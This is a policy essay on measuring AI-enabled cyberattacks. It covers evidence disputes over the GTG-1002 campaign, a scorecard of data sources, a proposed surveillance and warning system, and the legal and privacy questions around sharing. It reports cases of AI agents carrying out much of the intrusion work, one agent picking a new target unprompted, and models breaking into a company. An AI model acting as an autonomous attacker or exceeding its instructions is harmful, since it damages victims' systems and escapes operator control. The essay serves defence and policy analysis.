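When Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in November 2025, many security researchers objected that they had no way to check it. Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical details (such as internet addresses and file fingerprints) that other organisations can search for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing products could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. A pseudonymous security specialist, djnn, found none of the details such reports normally include, such as domain names, dates and the attackers' tools. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that the site's requests for technical information went unanswered.

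Probably the most useful objection came from Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the model's output was.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does compete with such models, which is a good reason to check its evidence but doesn't show that its account is false.

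Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered several of these points in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to give them to the public. He also said the campaign wasn't fully automatic, because people had built the framework that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and reviewed Claude's findings before it moved on to the next step. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

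#### What the evidence supports

The claim that the attackers used Claude is the strongest, because Anthropic had the logs. Most of the criticism doesn't address that claim. Publishing indicators would have helped possible victims find out whether the group had attacked them. It would not have shown how much of the work Claude did, since an open-source scanner has the same file fingerprint whether a person or an agent runs it.

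The estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work is much harder to assess. Anthropic wrote that the pace of the operation "proves" the use of an autonomous model. Several requests a second do prove that nobody was typing each one, but the people who built the framework may have decided many of the steps in advance. In one of Anthropic's two timed examples, people spent 2 to 10 minutes on review while Claude worked for one to four hours. In the other, they spent 5 to 20 minutes while Claude worked for two to six hours. People therefore accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the working time, which is broadly consistent with Anthropic's estimate. But the examples leave out the time spent building the framework, and working time is a poor measure of who made the important decisions. A log of every human intervention, with names removed, would resolve much of Easterly's objection.

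Klein's estimate of ten people is the main evidence that AI made a difference. It is an expert's judgement about a hypothetical team. It may well be right, but outsiders can't test it without knowing what the tasks were.

Klein cited two reasons for linking the campaign to China: its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. These hours suggest that the campaign needed people to keep it going, too. Klein said he couldn't reveal all the evidence. Anthropic hasn't shown the public the overlaps, which are potentially strong evidence. The working hours are public, but they would be easy to fake.

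Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could have used private ones, and speculated that they wanted the world to notice. Anthropic's later cases make the choice of Claude look less odd, since a Russian espionage group also used it despite the same risk of exposure.

Anthropic has since published more of the kind of detail its critics wanted. Its September 2026 report lists indicators for several new cases, including addresses that attackers used. This answers Beaumont's objection for those cases but adds no technical evidence about GTG-1002. Later attacks by other groups make such a campaign easier to believe, but they don't confirm how this one worked. Mittelsteadt and colleagues repeat the 80 to 90% figure but add no independent evidence for it.

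### How certain is certain enough?

The evidence on GTG-1002 is good enough for some purposes and too weak for others.

To count AI-enabled attacks for a trend, analysts only need to establish that attackers used AI, not who the attackers were. They can misclassify some attacks as long as the error rate is known and steady. If 80% of the cases in the "probable" tier really involve AI, then about 160 out of 200 such cases do, and analysts don't need to know which ones. GTG-1002 clearly belongs in the count, even if its operators weren't Chinese and Claude did only half the work.

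A defensive warning must describe the attack method reliably, but it seldom has to identify the attacker. The FBI's November alert on ARTEX covered criminals and states together. Its December notice named no victims and gave no count of incidents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), but organisations could still act on its advice. A mistaken warning usually does much less harm than a missing one, so fairly weak evidence can justify a warning. By this standard, Anthropic's first report described the method well enough to alert people but gave them too little to search for.

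Sanctions punish a named person, organisation or state, so the government has to be confident about who directed the attack. It doesn't have to meet the standard of a criminal trial, and it can often rely partly on secret intelligence. Whether the attacker used AI may hardly matter. To impose sanctions over GTG-1002, a government would need to see the evidence that Klein withheld, and preferably have some of its own, because the attackers' working hours and a plausible list of targets would not be enough.

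Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed a particular crime. Breaking into a computer is generally illegal with or without AI, so they may never have to prove that a model was used, although its logs could be their best evidence. They would have to show who gave the instructions. The name on a résumé is an excellent lead, but a defendant could say that someone else was using the account.

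Intent could be harder to prove when an AI agent makes the decisions. A prosecutor with a complete record of the agent's actions could still struggle to prove that any person intended them. In the case that Unit 42 investigated, the operator sent one instruction, and the agent then picked a new target without being told to. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, although its models had broken into his company. ARTEX's developer denies responsibility for crimes that other people commit with the tool.

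## How should the signals be combined, and who should run the system?

Perhaps nobody needs to track attackers' use of AI. Britain's NCSC concluded in November 2026, as Martin reported, that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. The AI agents were finding familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A hospital with little money should arguably spend it on removing such keys, whether people or AI agents are looking for them, and a government could pay for more of that work instead of counting attacks.

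### Which decisions depend on AI use

The objection is right about most decisions that a single organisation makes. An organisation should require a second proof of identity at sign-in, delete unused keys and keep backups whether its attackers are people or AI agents. During an intrusion, it should cut off the intruder before investigating whether AI was involved. If the intruder stole customers' data, the customers need to know either way.

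Decisions about AI models, however, depend on which models attackers use. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* suggests that if most attackers relied on one commercial model, a government could reasonably require stronger safeguards on it or restrict who may use it. The same restrictions would mainly burden security researchers if most attackers ran open-weight models instead. The intrusions could look identical to victims in both cases, so a government without data on AI use would have to guess which kind of model most attackers were using.

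How fast a company should patch depends only partly on whether attackers use AI, because it can measure how soon they exploit new flaws without knowing what tools they use. But fast patching needs more staff and breaks more systems, so it matters whether attackers will keep up their pace. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal civilian agencies as little as three days to repair the most dangerous flaws, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). One unusually quick criminal gang would justify a few weeks of overtime, while widespread use of AI agents that turn patches into exploits would justify hiring more staff.

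Evidence of AI use also affects what advice a warning should include and where defence money should go. If AI mostly improves phishing, for example, organisations can spend more on staff training and email filters. If agents now let attackers search every small clinic and school for weaknesses with little effort, a government has a reason to pay for automatic protection for them, since they used to be too small to interest a skilled attacker.

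The NCSC's position moved within a week. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest practice network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, although nobody had planted a flaw in it, and the NCSC now wanted organisations to patch within hours (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)). The NCSC's earlier statement was about attacks that had happened, while this one was about what models can do in tests, so the two are compatible. But somebody had to examine those attacks for the NCSC to know they weren't novel, and somebody has to keep examining attacks to notice when that changes.

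The objection does limit how much surveillance is worth buying. A system that took money from basic repairs would probably do more harm than good, which is a reason to start with the smallest system that could inform these decisions.

### A scorecard of the sources

The marks below are rough judgements of how well each source, as it stood in early December 2026, could be used to count AI-enabled attacks. They use CDC's nine attributes.

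| Attribute | AI companies' logs | Victims' telemetry | Attackers' servers and consoles | Honeypots | Incident databases | Mandatory reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Flexibility | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Data quality | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Acceptability | Fair | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
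| Sensitivity | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Predictive value positive | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Representativeness | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Timeliness | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Stability | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |

The reasons for the poor marks are:

- **AI companies' logs** are unrepresentative because each covers one company's users and none covers open-weight models. They are unstable because a company can stop publishing or change its classifiers whenever it likes.
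- **Victims' telemetry** isn't simple to interpret, since an analyst has to rule out scripts and employees' own agents. Mistakes at this stage lower its predictive value. Many investigators never look for AI, which leaves gaps in the data and makes sensitivity poor. Acceptability is poor because victims gain little by sharing. CISA runs a system called Automated Indicator Sharing, through which organisations exchange technical traces of attacks, and the DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) found that it had lost 65% of its users since 2020.
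- **Attackers' servers and consoles** are visible only when their operators leave them exposed, so scans miss many attackers and over-represent careless ones. A new default setting in one tool could hide most of its consoles, which makes the counts unstable.
- **Honeypots** miss attackers who choose their targets or use AI only to prepare. Both their sensitivity and their representativeness suffer.
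- **Incident databases** contain only attacks that somebody noticed, recognised as AI-enabled and wrote about. They are therefore insensitive, late and skewed towards remarkable cases. The most useful one depends on a single volunteer, so it could stop at any time.
- **Mandatory reports** mostly come from forms that don't ask about AI. The missing answers make data quality, sensitivity and predictive value poor for this purpose. Legal forms can take years to change, so flexibility is poor too.

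None of the six sources has good sensitivity, so a better database or a larger set of decoys wouldn't be enough. The system has to combine the sources so that each can catch attacks the others miss.

AI companies' logs and victims' telemetry are the best signals to combine, because the logs can prove that a model issued a command and the telemetry can prove that it reached a real network. For attackers who avoid commercial models, honeypots and recovered servers can partly replace the logs, as BOSSAI's servers did for Acronis. Mandatory reports have the broadest coverage, and fully investigating a random sample of them would add much of the information on AI that they lack.

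An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, uses it only to write tools and then attacks a chosen target by hand will seldom leave evidence of AI that others can see. No combination of the six sources can count such attackers, and anyone who publishes a total should state that it leaves them out.

### A minimum design

A useful first version would need six parts.

1. **A shared case definition.** Every participant would use the draft definition, with its three tiers of evidence. The participants should agree on any changes before they start counting, and publish later ones with the old and new counts side by side.

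2. **Five standard fields on incident forms.** The first would ask whether anyone checked for AI use, and whether they found none, suspected it or found evidence. The second would describe the evidence, and the third the AI's role and the stages where it took part. The fourth would hold the dates when the attack started, when someone discovered it and when someone recognised AI. The fifth would be an event number that a supplier and its clients could share.

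3. **Fixed decoy sites.** Their addresses and tests would stay the same for a year at a time, with staged attacks every month.

4. **Routine counts from AI companies, with denominators.** Each quarter a company would report how many accounts it had, how many its investigators examined, how many they banned for cyber misuse and how many of those had attempted an intrusion. The denominators would show whether bans had risen only because investigators examined more accounts. The company would report even if it found nothing, because otherwise nobody could tell a quiet quarter from a missing report.

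5. **One body that matches cases.** It would compare the target, the time and the commands in an AI company's logs with those in a victim's records. A match would confirm a case and prevent the body from counting it twice. It would also compare logs from different AI companies, to find attacks split between them.

6. **Alarm levels tied to named actions.** Without these, the body could produce excellent figures that nobody used.

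| Level | Trigger | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check | The decoys' running total passes its lower limit, or one AI company reports an unusual campaign | An analyst at the matching body looks for duplicates and changed tests within a day |
| 2. Private warning | Two sources with different weaknesses agree, or a log names organisations under attack | The matching body warns likely targets, and any AI company whose service the attacker is using, within hours |
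| 3. Public warning | Several organisations report attacks through a weakness that many others share | The national cyber agency publishes the method within three days and shortens patching deadlines for government systems |
| 4. Policy review | Over two quarters, matched cases show one model doing much of the work in many attacks | The ministry responsible for AI decides within 60 days whether to require more safeguards, and publishes its reasons |

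The limits and deadlines are starting points. After a year, the body should list what people did at each level, and change or remove any level that nobody acted on.

### One imaginary campaign

Suppose a criminal group uses AI agents to attack 40 clinics through a flaw in their appointment-booking software. The agents run on a commercial model, which the group accesses with stolen API keys, for 12 of the clinics and on an open-weight model for the other 28.

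On the first day, the agents also probe some of the fixed decoys while searching the internet for the software. Several agents pass the decoys' test for AI, and the running total crosses its lower limit. An analyst confirms that nobody has changed the decoys. The body now knows that more agents than usual are active, but not whom they are attacking.

On the second day, the AI company notices the stolen keys and finds the addresses of the 12 clinics in its logs. The matching body warns all 12. The agents have already broken into six, but the other six take the booking software offline in time.

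On the fourth day, nine more clinics report break-ins, all carried out with the open-weight model. Each clinic has ticked "nobody checked" for AI use. The body sees that the flaw is the same and asks investigators to look for signs of AI use, and they find files from an agentic offensive framework. On the fifth day, the national agency publishes a warning about the booking software without naming any clinic.

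A month later, the six clinics that were breached before the private warning have also filed reports. The body now has 12 clinics from the AI company's logs and 15 from reports. Six clinics are on both lists, so the total is 21, not 27. The 12 in the logs become confirmed cases once the clinics find the same commands in their telemetry, and the other nine are probable cases.

The capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of about 29 attacks from these lists, well short of the true 40. The remaining 19 clinics kept out the open-weight agents without noticing them, so they had nothing to report, and no AI company had a log. A real agency wouldn't know the true figure, but it should treat 29 as too low because attacks like these go unrecorded.

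If the group had used only the open-weight model, the decoys would still have given the first hint, but nobody would have had a list of targets. The private warnings could not have gone out until the first victims reported, and the six clinics that escaped might not have escaped. The design works much better against attackers who use commercial models, so it will become less useful if attackers stop using them.

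### Who should run it

Egan and Nie propose an independent AI Security Review Board, with full-time members from government, industry and civil society and the power to compel companies to hand over evidence. It is modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to investigate major incidents. After Chinese state-backed hackers got into US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, that board found "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", and Microsoft said it was working on all 16 recommendations the board had made to it. But the board's members were part-time and could not subpoena evidence, and the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025.

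A new board could settle disputes that routine data can't. With subpoena power, it could have read Anthropic's logs of the GTG-1002 campaign and reported how often people had to step in. It would be a poor choice for daily surveillance because thorough investigations take months and a board can take on only a few. Its powers also wouldn't reach a foreign developer of open-weight models. Congress would need to create the board by law, since an administration can close one created only by executive decision.

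*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would collect and compare signals from AI companies, cloud platforms and others that run infrastructure for agents. The proposed exchange would resemble the Global Signal Exchange, a clearing house for data about online scams, and is close to the matching body in the minimum design. The proposal doesn't settle how to make companies take part. The exchange should also receive incident reports, because the companies' signals alone would miss much of what victims know.

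AI companies could also share more information with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, already have an agreement to share information about threats. The forum is well placed to notice an attacker who spreads work over several members' models, and could probably start comparing suspicious accounts sooner than a new public body. But it has no reports from victims and doesn't cover most developers of open-weight models. Someone else should also publish the counts, because governments might use them to regulate the forum's members.

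Existing government centres have one advantage, which is that victims already know them. CISA will receive the mandatory reports when the American rule takes effect. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says CISA has tried to improve the quality and timeliness of the data it shares. But CISA's loss of users suggests that companies didn't find the older system worth the trouble. The NCSC recognised the autumn rise from victims' reports, but it belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so some AI companies may hesitate to give it their customers' prompts.

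The best arrangement is probably a small exchange that does the matching and publishes the counts, with its budget and right to publish protected by law. National agencies would issue the warnings. Each year, a review board would investigate a few cases in which the records conflict or an important claim rests on one company's word. A country that can't set up all of this could begin by adding the five fields to its incident forms, which requires no new institution.

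### Legal protection for sharing

An American company that shares details of an attack may worry that customers will sue it or that a regulator will use the details against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explains that the Act limits liability for sharing, exempts sharing from antitrust law, keeps the information out of public-records requests and restricts how regulators can use it. The antitrust exemption matters particularly to AI companies because they compete with one another.

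Egan and Nie wanted Congress to renew the law for the long term, because it was then due to expire in September 2026. Congress extended it by only ten weeks, and as of late November it was due to expire on 11 December. It had already lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The House of Representatives has included a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long renewal only with provisions to stop CISA from restricting free speech.

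It isn't clear how much the lapses hurt sharing, because nobody has published figures from before and after. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said that some organisations had stopped sharing altogether until the protections returned (Alger, 2026, in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange data, hadn't seen much change, and Computer Weekly judged the effect of the 2025 lapse to be limited. Automated Indicator Sharing had already lost users before the first lapse. The inspector general reported those losses days beforehand, when the law had been in force without a break for almost ten years. Legal protection may be necessary for sharing, but it wasn't enough to keep those users.

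The law also predates generative AI. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told GAO that this makes AI-specific threats hard to report, and that uncertainty about liability is a major reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. Long-term liability protection is among the 16 policy options in GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). A renewed law should state that it covers prompts, agents' session records and an AI company's counts of misuse. It should protect companies from liability for sharing records, but not for any careless security or ignored misuse that the records reveal. Otherwise, companies could use the exchange to escape responsibility.

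### Privacy, cost and commercial interest

An AI company's logs contain people's medical questions, business plans and private code. SecurityWeek's *Can AI Early Warning Systems Reboot the Threat Intel Industry?* points out that providers have taken on a policing role whose legal and ethical limits are unsettled. A matching body would extend that role, because it could connect a person's prompts with other companies' records.

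Companies should keep their own logs and share data only after an investigator has found good evidence of an attempted intrusion. Even then, they should pass on only the details needed for matching, which are the target, the time and the commands. The body could then ask for more about a particular case. Automatically forwarding everything a classifier flags would be the worst design, because nearly all of it could be innocent. The body should delete unmatched records after a fixed period, and the law should forbid other agencies from searching its files for unrelated purposes. These limits will make the system less sensitive, since the body may never learn of an attack whose parts all look innocent. They are still worth accepting, at least until the body has shown that it can be trusted with more data.

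Most of the money would go to investigations. New fields on a form cost little, and decoys need only a small team. If a full investigation cost $50,000, investigating 100 randomly chosen break-ins a year would cost $5 million. A government that couldn't afford this could investigate fewer and accept wider margins of error, but it should still choose them at random.

Honest reporting could also put an AI company at a disadvantage. The company that looks hardest for misuse will find the most, so readers may conclude that its model is the most dangerous, while a rival that barely looks may seem safe. The exchange could reduce this problem by hiring testers to stage misuse on each company's service, then publishing the share of staged cases each company caught alongside the number of cases it reported. Until the exchange has those results, it should publish only the combined total for all companies.

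Security companies have a different concern, since being first with a discovery brings them customers. The exchange could let them announce their findings under their own names, provided they filed the case record at once so that other defenders didn't have to wait for the announcement.
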